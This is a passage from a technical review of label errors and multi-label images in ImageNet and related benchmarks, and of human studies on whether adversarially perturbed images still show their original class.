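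The annotators were not experts on species either, although ImageNet has many animal classes. One image labelled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, an American snake that non-experts can hardly tell apart from the viper. The annotators confirmed this only by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. In an earlier project, *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024), an expert checked four classes from the weasel family. The labels were correct for 68% of the "mink" images, 44% of "weasel", 32% of "polecat" and 2% (one image) of "black-footed ferret". In the last class, 80% of the images show domestic ferrets, which have no class of their own. The expert could not identify the animal with certainty in 30% of the "mink" images.

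ReImageNet gives each image a set of correct classes but not the share of people who would choose each one. This works well for the desk with several objects but poorly for an object that people cannot identify, because only a soft label would record their doubt. For example, Volkov and colleagues labelled white cream on people's skin as sunscreen in a photograph of a beach and as body paint in a photograph of what looks like a festival, but they acknowledge that either label could be right for both.

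### Why earlier counts differ

Many of these problems come from how ImageNet's makers collected the labels. As Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) explain in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, the makers entered each class name into search engines and used it as a provisional label for the resulting pictures. They then showed paid online workers grids of these pictures and asked which ones contained an object of that class. Workers had to ignore other objects and did not know what the other 999 classes were. A desk photograph that came up in a search for "mouse" passed this check because it contained a mouse.

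People accept too many labels when asked whether an image contains a given class. When Tsipras and colleagues asked new annotators this for a range of classes, some other class got at least as many votes as the original label on nearly 40% of the images. Annotators often accepted several classes even when they saw only one object. They accepted far fewer when they saw the candidate classes side by side and had to choose.

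In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) produced the first new labels for the whole validation set, called ReaL ("reassessed labels"). They used six classifiers to propose candidate classes and kept the original label without a human check wherever all six agreed with it. Five people then rated each of the other 24,889 images. They answered "yes" to a class if they were 95% sure it was present, "no" if they were 95% sure it was absent, and "maybe" otherwise. A statistical model combined the answers, allowing for each rater's error rate. This left 7,443 images with several labels and 3,163 with none.

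In the same year, Shankar and colleagues had three experts review the predictions of 70 models on 20,000 images, according to a later paper that builds on their labels. Tsipras and colleagues had annotators choose one class for each distinct object in 10,000 images. The table compares these studies with the two recent ones, using the counts from Volkov and colleagues and from Kisel and colleagues. The last column includes images left with no label.

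| Study | Images | What received a label | Multi-label images | Images whose original label did not survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beyer and colleagues, 2020 | 50,000, about half of them rated by people | classes that raters were confident they saw | 14.9% | 15.4% |
| Shankar and others, 2020 | 20,000 | model predictions that experts accepted | 18.3% | 4.5% |
| Tsipras and colleagues, 2020 | 10,000 | one class per distinct object | 21.6% | 18.0% |
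| Kisel and colleagues, 2026 | 31,250, mostly without wildlife | every object | 37.9% | 13.8% |
| Volkov and colleagues, 2026 | 50,000 | every object that stands out at first sight | 33.3% | 12.1% |

The multi-label rate depends heavily on the instructions. A rater told to label every object would include a half-hidden keyboard that a rater who must be 95% sure would leave out. Annotators also need a rule for parts, since nearly every picture of a car shows a car wheel, which is a separate ImageNet class. The classes offered by the software also affect the rate, because people seldom add others. The two highest rates come from teams that share members. The fall from 37.9% to 33.3% may reflect the decision to leave out inconspicuous objects, but the later count also includes the wildlife classes, so the effect of the new rule alone is unknown.

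The last column varies just as much. Tsipras and colleagues' annotators were not experts and had to pick one class per object, so they could choose "toy terrier" over a correct label such as "Scotch terrier". Experts who reviewed predictions one at a time rejected far fewer of the original labels. ReImageNet's 12% comes from a more thorough procedure than either, but it is still an estimate under one set of rules.

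Volkov and colleagues also list a multi-label rate of 11.0% for Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, but this figure is not comparable with the others because it covers only images that an algorithm had flagged as suspicious. Five workers checked each of the 5,440 flagged images and could choose the original label, one alternative, both or neither. A majority chose "both" for 597 images, which is 11.0% of the flagged images but only 1.2% of the full validation set.

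The studies also disagree on individual images. Kisel and colleagues compared the earlier relabelling efforts in 2024 and found that 57.2% of the validation images had been reviewed by more than one of them. All the reviewers had given identical labels for only 33% of the set. Whether a classifier's answer counts as correct can therefore depend on which set of corrected labels a researcher uses.

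Duplicate images provide evidence of multiple correct labels that does not depend on any annotator's instructions. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) found 797 validation images with pixel-identical copies in the training set, where each copy had a different label from the validation image. Of the 331 training labels they could check against the correct classes for the matching validation image, 66% were also correct. These duplicates can't be used to estimate a rate for the whole dataset, because ImageNet's makers seem to have removed duplicates within each class and left only those in different classes. But they show that the original labeling process could give one photograph two labels, and that both were often correct.

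### ImageNetV2

ImageNetV2 is a set of 10,000 photographs collected in 2019 by much the same method as the original ImageNet validation set. Classifiers are typically 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on it, and researchers have long debated why. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (Anzaku, Hong and colleagues, 2024) found that 47.88% of the ImageNetV2 images have at least two correct labels and 1.29% have none.

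Annotators chose from 20 candidate classes per image, proposed by a strong classifier. Two people labelled each image, and a more experienced annotator reviewed the 6,425 images where the two disagreed or left out the original label. The reviewers saw the earlier selections already ticked and had to untick any that were wrong. This may have raised the rate of images with several labels, since leaving a doubtful label in place takes less effort than removing it.

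In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) compare this 48% with about 16% for the original validation set, using the ReaL labels and leaving out images with no label. They conclude that ImageNetV2 contains many more multi-label images, but the two percentages come from different procedures. Shankar and others labelled 1,000 images from each set in one study and found that 30.0% of the original images and 34.4% of the ImageNetV2 images were multi-label, a difference only about twice its standard error. Most of the gap between 16% and 48% therefore probably comes from the annotation rules.

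Images with several correct labels account for part of the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2's new photographs. Among 315 classifiers, the drop ranged from about 6 to 14 points when only the gold label counted, and from 0 to 11 points when any correct label did. Under the first rule, a classifier was marked wrong if it chose a correct label other than the recorded one.

### Attacking a desk photograph

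Suppose a classifier labels the desk photograph "computer mouse", which matches the gold label. An attacker adds faint noise, and the label changes to "computer keyboard". A standard robustness test counts this as a successful attack, even though the keyboard is clearly visible and both labels are correct. The test would do the same if the label changed to any of the other six correct classes.

How often this happens depends on the attack. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong answer in advance. A target drawn at random from the 999 other classes will be one of the seven correct ones less than 1% of the time. In an untargeted attack, any change of label counts as success, and the easiest change is often to a class to which the classifier already assigns a high probability. On a photograph of several objects, that class may well be another object in the picture. Beyer and colleagues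 found that classifiers' second and third predictions were correct far more often than expected by chance, even though the classifiers were trained with only one label per image.

The relabelling studies did not attack any classifiers, so they cannot show how many successful attacks change the prediction to a correct class. ReImageNet gives a rough upper limit on the number of images where this can happen. About 31% of the images have several correct classes that include the gold label, and images with synonymous classes, such as "laptop" and "notebook", are additional to that 31%.

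Accuracy on unmodified images does little to reveal this problem, because classifiers learn which correct label ImageNet tends to record. For images labelled "desktop computer", Beyer and colleagues calculated that picking a correct class at random would match the ImageNet label about 30% of the time, but two of the best classifiers matched it 71% of the time. Tsipras and colleagues report that people tend to name the military uniform as the main object in photographs labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, but classifiers still answer "pickelhaube". An attack can disturb this learned preference and still leave the classifier naming something in the image.

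The noise has still changed the classifier's answer, which matters to anyone who needs the same answer each time, but a scoring rule that accepts any correct label would not count the change as an error.

Wrong gold labels cause a different error. If a classifier labels the sidewinder a Saharan horned viper, an attack that changes its answer to "sidewinder" corrects it, but the test counts the attack as a success. If the classifier answers "sidewinder" without any attack, the test marks that correct answer wrong. For the 3.8% of images that show no ImageNet class, no answer is correct, so an attack can't change a correct answer to a wrong one.

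### Why failures collect bad labels

A dataset with few bad labels can still have many among the images that a classifier gets wrong. Suppose that 5% of 10,000 images have bad labels, and that a classifier fails on 50% of these and on 5% of the rest. Then

- 500 images have bad labels, and the classifier fails on 250 of them;
- 9,500 images have good labels, and the classifier fails on 475 of them.

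Of the 725 failures, 250 have bad labels, or about 34%. Anyone who collects the failures gets nearly seven times the original concentration of bad labels. In general, if b is the share of bad labels, and f₁ and f₂ are the failure rates on badly and well labelled images, the share of bad labels among the failures is

b f₁ / (b f₁ + (1 − b) f₂).

The failure rate on badly labelled images is high because a classifier that recognises the object correctly is still marked wrong. As classifiers improve, bad labels account for a larger share of the failures. If the failure rate on well labelled images falls from 5% to 1% and nothing else changes, that share rises to 72%. For a weak classifier that fails on 30% of the well labelled images, it is only 8%.

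The same arithmetic applies to attacks. If an attack succeeds on every image, bad labels remain at 5% of its successes. Their share rises when an attack succeeds on only some images, as it does against a robust classifier, and succeeds more often on those with bad labels. Images with several correct labels are probably easier targets because the classifier has other plausible labels to choose from. Tsipras and colleagues found that even without an attack, every classifier they tested was at least ten percentage points less accurate on images with several objects. The difference almost disappeared when they counted the label of any object in the image as correct.

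Label problems can be heavily concentrated among images where a classifier disagrees with the gold label. Northcutt and colleagues used an algorithm to flag ImageNet images for which a classifier gave another class a much higher probability than the gold label. Workers did not confirm the original label as the single right answer for 2,916 of the 5,440 flagged images, or 54%. This includes 597 images for which both the original label and the suggested alternative were correct. At least 5.8% of the full set therefore has a label problem, and the share could be higher because nobody checked the remaining images.

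CIFAR-10 had far fewer bad labels. The algorithm flagged 275 of the 10,000 test images, and workers rejected the original label for 54 of them (20% of the flagged images and 0.54% of the test set). They found no flagged images with two correct labels, which suggests that multi-label images are a much smaller problem for robustness tests on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet.

Vasudevan and colleagues examined the failures of a large classifier that matched the gold label on 89.5% of the validation images. They tested it on the 20,000 images relabelled by Shankar and others, accepting any class already listed as correct. Five reviewers checked the 676 apparent mistakes that remained and found that in 298 of them (44%), the classifier's answer was correct or could not be settled, or the original label was at fault. In one image, the classifier had called a yellow car a taxi, though only the colour suggested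 that it was one. The reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background, looked up its taxis and found the same model and style of number plate.

The result was similar on ImageNetV2, where 47 of 100 sampled apparent mistakes were correct answers or had faulty labels. The reviewers could see the classifier's answer and its confidence, which may have made them more willing to accept it. But they also judged about 41% of the 378 remaining ImageNet mistakes to be obvious to anyone who knows the classes, so they were not simply lenient.

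### Label errors in ImageNet-A

ImageNet-A consists of 7,500 natural photographs from ImageNet classes, chosen because classifiers got them wrong. The images are unaltered, but they count as adversarial examples in the broad sense if people would label them correctly. Choosing images this way should make bad labels more common in ImageNet-A than in ImageNet.

Volkov and colleagues estimated how much more common without relabelling the photographs. They used two models that tend to make different mistakes, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2, and looked only at images on which both gave the same answer. On ImageNet images from the classes that ImageNet-A covers, the shared answer conflicted with the ReImageNet labels 2.57% of the time. On ImageNet-A, the models agreed on 3,541 images, and their answer conflicted with the dataset's label on 14.80% of them. If the models are wrong together about equally often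 on both sets, the difference must come from bad labels in ImageNet-A:

(14.80% − 2.57%) × 3,541 ≈ 433 images.

Volkov and colleagues call this a lower bound because it leaves out any bad labels among the 3,959 images on which the models disagreed. It would mean at least 5.8% of ImageNet-A images have bad labels.

The estimate holds only if agreement between the two models is as reliable on ImageNet-A as on ImageNet, which is doubtful. The photographs are in ImageNet-A because earlier classifiers misclassified them, and whatever caused those errors, such as an unusual background, could lead both newer models to make the same mistake. Some of the 433 labels would then be correct, and the figure would not be a lower bound.

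The comparison also treats the two datasets differently, because on ImageNet the models' answer could match any of the correct classes in ReImageNet, while ImageNet-A has only one label per image. If a photograph shows a squirrel on a bench and both models name the bench, the answer counts as a conflict, although the label "squirrel" is incomplete rather than wrong. Such an image is still a poor test of a classifier.

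The results for two other datasets give some idea of how much this matters:

| Dataset | Images on which both models agree | Conflict with the dataset's label | Conflict on ImageNet, same classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 3,541 | 14.80% | 2.57% |
| ImageNetV2 | 6,801 | 11.15% | 4.74% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 33,120 | 13.38% | 4.74% |

The conflict rate on ImageNetV2 is 6.4 percentage points higher than on ImageNet, even though its photographs were not chosen for being misclassified. On ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings, it is 8.6 points higher. Ordinary labelling errors and the use of a single label could therefore account for a good part of the 12.2-point gap on ImageNet-A. But that gap is the largest among the six datasets Volkov and colleagues examined, both in percentage points and as a ratio, as the selection effect predicts. Finding out how many ImageNet-A labels are wrong would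 require people to relabel its photographs under the same rules as ReImageNet.

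## What people see in images attacked within a pixel limit

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier of its time. It correctly labelled 93.68% of the 10,000 test images when they were untouched and 73.71% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Three members of the research team and the multimodal model GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the classifier got wrong. From their answers, Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that 727 of these images (28%) were invalid because the gold label no longer fitted.

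The record has hardly changed since. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists the same model first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10, and the highest figure in Bunzel's comparison is 75.28%. The 2,629 images therefore still show how a classifier close to the best available fails.

### Four raters and a validity rule

The human raters used a web page headed "Guess the perturbed image!" They chose one of the ten classes for an attacked image, marked their confidence as low or higher, and then did the same for the clean version. To separate two overlapping classes, the instructions defined "automobile" as including SUVs and "truck" as only big trucks, and excluded pickups from both. GPT-4 labelled only the attacked images, under similar written instructions.

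Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that the average human would label 90.46% of the whole attacked test set correctly. They assume that people would get all 7,371 of the model's correct images right, so only the remaining 1,675 correct answers come from the raters:

(9,046 − 7,371) / 2,629 = 1,675 / 2,629 ≈ 64%.

GPT-4 chose the gold label for 1,160 of the 2,629 images, or 44%. Assuming that people would choose the gold label for all of the other 7,371 is generous, because the average CIFAR-10H worker chose a different label for about 5% of unaltered images. If people did so for 3% of the 7,371, the estimate would drop from 90.46% to about 88%.

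An attacked image counts as valid if it meets either of two conditions:

- at least two of the four raters chose the gold label;
- at least one human chose it with high confidence.

This left 1,902 valid images and 727 invalid ones. A single low-confidence match is not enough, because raters who were unsure often guessed correctly.

Bartoldson and colleagues call an invalid image "deceptive" if most of the humans gave the same wrong answer as the model. About 39% of the invalid images (some 284) are deceptive. Their examples include a horse that now looks like a dog and a deer that now looks like a bird. They call the remaining 443 or so "ambiguous" and describe them as showing no clear object.

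The rule is lenient towards images that divide people. Suppose an attacked image leaves everyone torn between the gold label and the model's answer, so that each of the four raters in effect tosses a coin and none is confident. In 11 cases out of 16, at least two raters will pick the gold label, and the image will count as valid. In the other five cases, at least two of the three humans will pick the model's answer, and the image will count as deceptive. The image can never count as ambiguous, even though raters are equally likely to pick either label. The group that Bartoldson and colleagues call ambiguous contains images whose wrong answers were scattered or settled on a class other than the model's.

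Three people are also too few to show how people in general would vote on any one image. When opinion on an image is evenly divided, the standard error of a three-person vote is 0.29, compared with 0.07 for the 51 votes per image in CIFAR-10H. The three were not independent either, since all belonged to the team that built the model. They knew they were looking at attacked images, and the web page showed them how often they had matched the gold label and the model. Someone who sees a dog but suspects a trick may look for traces of another animal and answer "horse". People who see the picture without warning might choose the gold label less often, in which case 727 would be too low.

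Bartoldson and colleagues put some of the images in an online quiz so others could add their answers, but no other group seems to have repeated the study with independent raters.

### Disagreement that was there before the attack

Some of the 2,629 images were hard to label even before the attack. The raters' average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions than on the clean ones, and every rater's accuracy fell by at least 21%. If these are percentage points, the raters disagreed with the gold label on about 11% of the clean images and 36% of the attacked ones.

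The estimated human accuracy of 90.46% is about 9.5 points short of perfect. The attack accounts for 0.25 × 2,629 / 10,000 ≈ 6.6 of those points. (If the 25% is a proportion rather than a difference in points, accuracy on the clean images was 85% and the attack accounts for 5.6 points.) The other 3.0 points, about a third of the shortfall, come from images that the raters would have mislabelled anyway, although Bartoldson and colleagues attribute the whole shortfall to invalid images produced by attacks.

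The 11% error rate on clean images is about twice that of the average CIFAR-10H worker on the full test set, as expected for images that a classifier gets wrong. The model misclassified about 632 of the 10,000 test images without any attack, and the 2,629 include all of these. If AutoAttack left those 632 unaltered, the entire drop in human accuracy comes from the other 1,997 images and averages about 33 points on them.

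The task order may have widened the gap slightly, because raters saw each clean image after its attacked version and so had a second look at the same scene. But a difference of 25 points is too large for the task order to explain.

The validity rule ignores the clean versions. If the raters mislabelled an image both before and after the attack, it counts as invalid even though the attack may have made no difference to them. Bartoldson and colleagues had the raters' answers for the clean versions, so they could have counted an image as spoiled by the attack only if its clean version had passed the same test.

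### The filtered benchmark

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the test. This raises their model's score from 73.71% to

7,371 / (10,000 − 727) = 7,371 / 9,273 ≈ 79.49%.

The estimate for the average human rises from 90.46% to 96.46%. The model still fails on 1,902 images that pass a lenient validity test, so invalid images account for just over a quarter of its failures.

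The filter's stated purpose is to show how close the model comes to human performance. Filtering changes that comparison very little, because the removed images were hard for people too. The model's score is 81.5% of the human score before filtering and 82.4% after.

The human estimate after filtering also implies that raters chose the gold label for about 83% of the valid images and 14% of the invalid ones, so the filtered set still contains plenty of disagreement.

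The new score is biased upward because nobody checked attacked versions of the 7,371 images on which the model kept the gold label. Some of those might no longer show the original class either, like the altered digits in Tramèr and colleagues' experiment. If 10% of the 7,371 were invalid, removing them too would lower the score to 77.7%. If invalid images were as common there as among the failures, the score would return to 73.71%. They are probably much rarer, since the attack did not succeed on those images, but only human raters could confirm this.

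The choice of excluded images also depends on which model AutoAttack was trying to fool. Every one of the 727 is a failure of this particular model. Suppose that a second model has the same robust accuracy of 73.71% but gets 300 of those 727 photographs right when AutoAttack targets it. On the filtered set it would score

(7,371 − 300) / 9,273 ≈ 76.3%,

three points less than the first model, although the two are equally robust on the full set. Meanwhile, the attack on the second model might spoil other photographs that remain in the test. A fair comparison would need new human labels for every model, and even then each model would face a different set of images. Filtering is also only one of several possible rules, and another could give the model credit for its answers on deceptive images.

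Bartoldson and colleagues had a further reason to suspect that no classifier could reach 100%. They trained classifiers of many sizes on varying amounts of synthetic data, fitted a formula to the loss under attack, and extrapolated to a network of unlimited size with unlimited perfect data. A loss of 0.48 remained. They convert losses to accuracies with a straight line fitted to their results:

1.2575 − 0.7496 × 0.48 ≈ 0.90.

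The predicted ceiling of 90% is close to the human estimate of 90.46%, and the researchers treat the match as support for both. But a second formula they fitted leaves a loss of 0.52, which the same line converts to 87%, so the closeness is partly luck. The human figure also measures how well people read images made to fool this one model, not how well they would read images from an attack designed to fool people.

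Invalid images can arise in training as well as in testing. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that a ten-step attack, of the kind used in adversarial training, changed into something between a horse and a dog. A classifier trained to label that image "horse" learns to disregard some of what people see in it. Bartoldson and colleagues present this as a preliminary example and did not measure how common such images are.

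### Wrong answers that people accept on ImageNet

Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, provide some evidence of how often an attack on an ImageNet photograph only replaces one correct label with another. They attacked images from 20 classes in up to ten small steps, which cut the accuracy of ResNet-101, a standard network, from 77.31% to 7.96%. They then showed each attacked image and the network's new prediction to five experienced Mechanical Turk workers and asked whether the predicted class was "relevant" for the image. At least four of the five said yes for 22.01% of the predictions.

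The percentage appears to refer to images that the network had labelled correctly before the attack. The attack lowered the network's accuracy by 69.35 points, and accepting the workers' verdicts restores 15.26 of them, or 22%. One example is a picture of a jeep with a red cross on it, which the network labelled "ambulance" after the attack.

The attack took ten steps of 0.001, so if pixel values run from 0 to 1, it changed each pixel by at most 1% of the brightness range. That is about a third of the usual CIFAR-10 limit. With changes this small, most of the accepted labels were probably just as acceptable before the attack. Stock and Cisse did not ask about the same labels on the clean images, so their data cannot confirm this. Their result is compatible with ReImageNet, where about 31% of the images have several correct classes including the gold label.

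The yes-or-no question probably inflated the 22%, as such questions did in Tsipras and colleagues' study. Acceptance rose to 30.80% for the same images and labels when Stock and Cisse showed workers only the eight image regions that had contributed most to the network's answer. This hid the parts of the image that counted against the label.

For comparison, Stock and Cisse asked workers the same question about the validation images that ResNet-101 got wrong without an attack. Accepting the workers' verdicts cut its error rate from 22.69% to 9.47%, so workers agreed with the network on 58% of its supposed mistakes. The lower figure for attacked images makes sense because this attack succeeded on nearly every image, whether or not a second label fit.

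### Digits without a consensus

In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) allowed for a third outcome, in which people neither keep the original label nor agree on a new one. Their attacks tried to change the digit that people see in an MNIST image without changing a classifier's answer, which is the opposite of AutoAttack's aim. For each of 100 test images, a program found a similar-looking training image of a different digit and altered the test image to look more like it. One version altered as few pixels as possible, about 26 on average. The other could alter every pixel by up to 0.3 of the brightness range, nearly ten times the usual limit on CIFAR-10.

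Forty people labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. Jacobsen and colleagues required at least 70% agreement before they treated an answer as settled:

| Attack | Agreement on a new digit | Agreement on the original digit | No consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| few pixels changed | 48 | 34 | 18 |
| every pixel changed by up to 0.3 | 14 | 74 | 12 |

The attacks caused almost all of this disagreement. Every evaluator correctly labelled the same 98 of the 100 original digits, and more than 90% correctly labelled the other two.

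Jacobsen and colleagues report success rates of 55% and 21% for the two attacks, each seven points higher than the number in the second column, because they use a weaker rule that accepts the most common answer even if its share is below 70%. This rule counts seven digits in each group as changed that the 70% rule counts as undecided. It counts the other digits without a consensus (11 in one group and 5 in the other) as failed attacks, although people did not agree that they still showed the original digit.

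Sampling error affects the boundary as well. The set-up implies about ten votes for each altered digit. If exactly 70% of all people would choose a new digit, a group of ten would give that digit fewer than seven votes about 35% of the time.

### Shifted choices and changed majorities

Several experiments have tested whether attacks designed for classifiers also influence people. Their results seem to conflict because the researchers measured different things. An attack can lead slightly more people to choose an answer without making it the most common one.

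Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people each image for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of noise patterns. They then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The attack targeted ten networks at once and could change each pixel value by up to 32 out of 255, four times the usual limit. As a control, the researchers flipped the attack's perturbation upside down before adding it to the image. The flipped perturbation was just as large but no longer lined up with the picture, and it hardly affected the networks.

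People made more mistakes with the real attack than with the control. In another test, participants had to choose between two wrong labels, such as cat or dog for an airplane. They chose the class that the attack had targeted more often than chance, so the noise did more than hide the object. But Elsayed and colleagues report that people with unlimited time generally still see the original class, and conclude that the attack had not changed the true class.

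Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. In an experiment with the same design and the same number of participants, the real attack raised the error rate by about 4 to 9 percentage points over the control. When people had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, they made errors on 13.5% of the attacked images and 8.9% of the controls, so the large majority of answers still named the right animal.

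Their main experiments used smaller changes and no time limit. Participants saw two altered versions of one photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat, even if the photograph showed something else. With changes of 2 out of 255, they chose the version that the attack had pushed towards "cat" 52% of the time, where chance was 50%. A neural network not used to make the images chose it 85.3% of the time. The effect on people grew with the size of the change, but they made few errors when asked to name the object, even at 16 out of 255.

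A preference of 52% is good evidence that human vision responds to the noise, but it is almost no evidence about whether a gold label remains correct, because the participants compared two images and did not label either. Someone can find one picture of an omelette slightly more cat-like than another and still have no doubt that both show an omelette.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found that attacks can change the label most people choose. They showed people images for 200 milliseconds and offered nine animal categories. When the attack targeted an adversarially trained network, about 90% of the answers no longer matched the original class. If the original class receives only 10% of answers on average, it can keep half of the votes on at most one image in five. When the attack aimed for a particular class, people chose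 that class about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Attacks on an ordinary network of the same design had almost no effect. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so haste does not explain the result.

The limit in this experiment was looser than the one on CIFAR-10. Gaziv and colleagues restricted the total change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all 150,528 colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing every value by the usual limit of 8/255 gives a total of about 12. With the most effective network, the share of people choosing the targeted class first passed 10% at a total of about 9, so changes of the size allowed by the usual limit can sway some people even on detailed photographs. The highest reported effects, however, are for a total of 30, about two and a half times as large as the usual limit allows.

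| Study | Largest change | Viewing time | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | 32/255 per value (40/255 when neither option was right) | about 63 ms | more errors; majority with unlimited time generally unchanged |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, main experiments | 16/255 per value | unlimited | slight preference between two versions of an image; few errors in naming it |
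| Gaziv and colleagues | total of 30, or about 20/255 per value on average | 200 ms | changed majority on most images |

### Why robust classifiers produce more invalid images

The difference Gaziv and colleagues found between ordinary and robust networks helps explain the 727 invalid images. Faint patterns that mean nothing to people change an ordinary network's classification. Adversarial training removes much of that sensitivity, so an attack has to alter features that people also use, such as edges and textures. As classifiers become more robust, a larger share of successful attacks should therefore change what people see.

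An earlier experiment with MNIST digits shows the trend clearly. In *Improved Network Robustness with Adversary Critic*, Matyasko and Chau (2018) attacked networks with different defences until each network gave the targeted answer with high confidence, however much the image had to change. Mechanical Turk workers then labelled the results. The second column below gives the average size of the change relative to the size of the image, both measured by the L2 norm.

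| Defence | Relative size of the change | Workers chose the targeted digit | Workers chose the original digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.17 | 0.6% | 98.7% |
| adversarial training | 0.30 | 19.0% | 77.2% |
| virtual adversarial training | 0.36 | 35.1% | 59.7% |
| margin maximisation | 0.45 | 60.5% | 34.5% |
| adversary critic | 0.58 | 88.0% | 9.9% |

The last defence is Matyasko and Chau's own. It trains the classifier so that attacked images become hard to distinguish from real examples of the targeted digit, so the high figure is partly by design. Only one worker labelled each image, so the table doesn't show how much people disagree about individual digits. The attacks also had no fixed limit, so the table can't show how many attacks within a given limit would be invalid. It does show that a set of images excluded after attacking one network may be quite the wrong set to exclude for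 another.

For photographs attacked within the usual limit, the closest thing to a follow-up of the CIFAR-10 study is an informal demonstration. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes attacks at 8/255 on a classifier that combines predictions from many layers of a network and several image resolutions. At a lecture in November 2024, the audience saw two attacked images and a short list of classes. Most called a house a road and a sea a mountain, as the classifier had. Two selected images with restricted answers are weak evidence of how often people make the same mistake as the classifier, though they fit the pattern.

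Fort also gives a practical reason for looking at attacked images. Another team had reported breaking this defence almost completely, but a programming error let their changes accumulate over up to 20 rounds. Each round stayed within 8/255 of the previous image instead of the original, so the total change could reach 160/255. The noise was obvious in the resulting images.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, provide strong evidence that a robust classifier can't stand in for human raters, even though attacks on such classifiers also sway people. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which a pair of robust ImageNet classifiers labeled differently, and asked ten people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier agreed with people only about half the time on the pictures it was used to make,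 no better than chance. The majority vote of the other participants predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time.

Seventeen other robust classifiers, not used to make the pictures, agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Classifiers with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people noticeably more often. The pictures lie outside any pixel limit around a real photograph, so these results do not contradict the shared errors on attacked photographs. But they do mean that a robust classifier's answer is a poor substitute for asking people, especially when an image has no labelled original.

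## Images generated or collected to fool classifiers, with no earlier label

When someone asks a generative model for a picture of a handwritten 5, the request is the only label the picture has. The model may have drawn a 6 instead, or a shape that half of people would read as a 5 and half as a 6. If a classifier then classifies the picture as a 6, an automated test counts that as an error in either case.

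The usual way of searching for such pictures makes doubtful ones more likely. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, ran the same search program with three kinds of image generator. Each generator turns a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into an image. The program starts from a vector whose image the classifier labels as intended and makes 25 slightly different versions of it. It scores each resulting image by

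p(intended class) − the highest p of any other class,

where p is the probability that the classifier gives to a class. The program then recombines and alters the vectors with the lowest scores, for up to 250 rounds, and stops at the first image with a negative score.

Suppose the classifier's probability for "5" falls over several rounds from 0.98 to 0.51 and then to 0.48, while its probability for "6" rises to 0.52. The program returns the last image, which is just past the classifier's border between the two classes. The search generally collects images like this, although a large final step can land well beyond the border. If people draw the border in roughly the same place, they will disagree about many of the images.

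A better classifier should place class boundaries closer to where people place them. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, cite an earlier human study of their own that is consistent with this. In that study, images that fooled a high-quality classifier were more likely to be invalid than images that fooled a poor one. The same selection effect arises in ImageNet-A, although its photographs come with labels.

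### Digits made to divide people

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence that people disagree about images near classifiers' decision boundaries. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, they deliberately made digits that people would read in different ways. They used a diffusion model trained on the handwritten digits in MNIST. The model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until an image appears.

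Wei and colleagues added a correction to every step. To make an image between 3 and 7, they took two classifiers and changed the image in the direction that reduces

−log p₁(3) − log p₂(7).

The first term shrinks as the first classifier becomes more confident of a 3, and the second as the second classifier becomes more confident of a 7. Meanwhile, the diffusion model pulls the image towards resembling a real digit. Without that pull, the same method produced noisy images that people labelled almost at random. For half of the dataset, Wei and colleagues instead used a single classifier and steered the images towards equal probabilities for the two digits.

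They also needed to exclude shapes that are not digits. They asked a separate group of people whether each of about 20,000 early images showed a digit, and trained a small network to predict the share who said yes. Its predictions helped guide how later images were made and filter out the worst. An image made with two classifiers stayed in the set only if each classifier gave its own target digit a probability above 90%. Because the two targets differed, at least one classifier would count as wrong whichever digit a dataset recorded for the image.

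Then 400 people labelled 500 images each, with no time limit. They had to choose a digit from 0 to 9 for each image and could not reject any. Wei and colleagues excluded 154 people who labelled fewer than 70% of a few ordinary MNIST digits correctly. The remaining 246 completed 116,715 trials on 19,943 images, which make up the variMNIST dataset.

An image counts as a success if its two target digits together receive at least 80% of the answers and each receives at least 10%. If the two digits reach 80% but one falls below 10%, the image counts as "bias", and anything else is a failure. Successes and biases made up nearly 80% of the images, so people mostly saw one or both of the intended digits. More than half of the images received at least two different answers. By comparison, Jacobsen and colleagues found complete agreement on 98 out of 100 ordinary MNIST digits.

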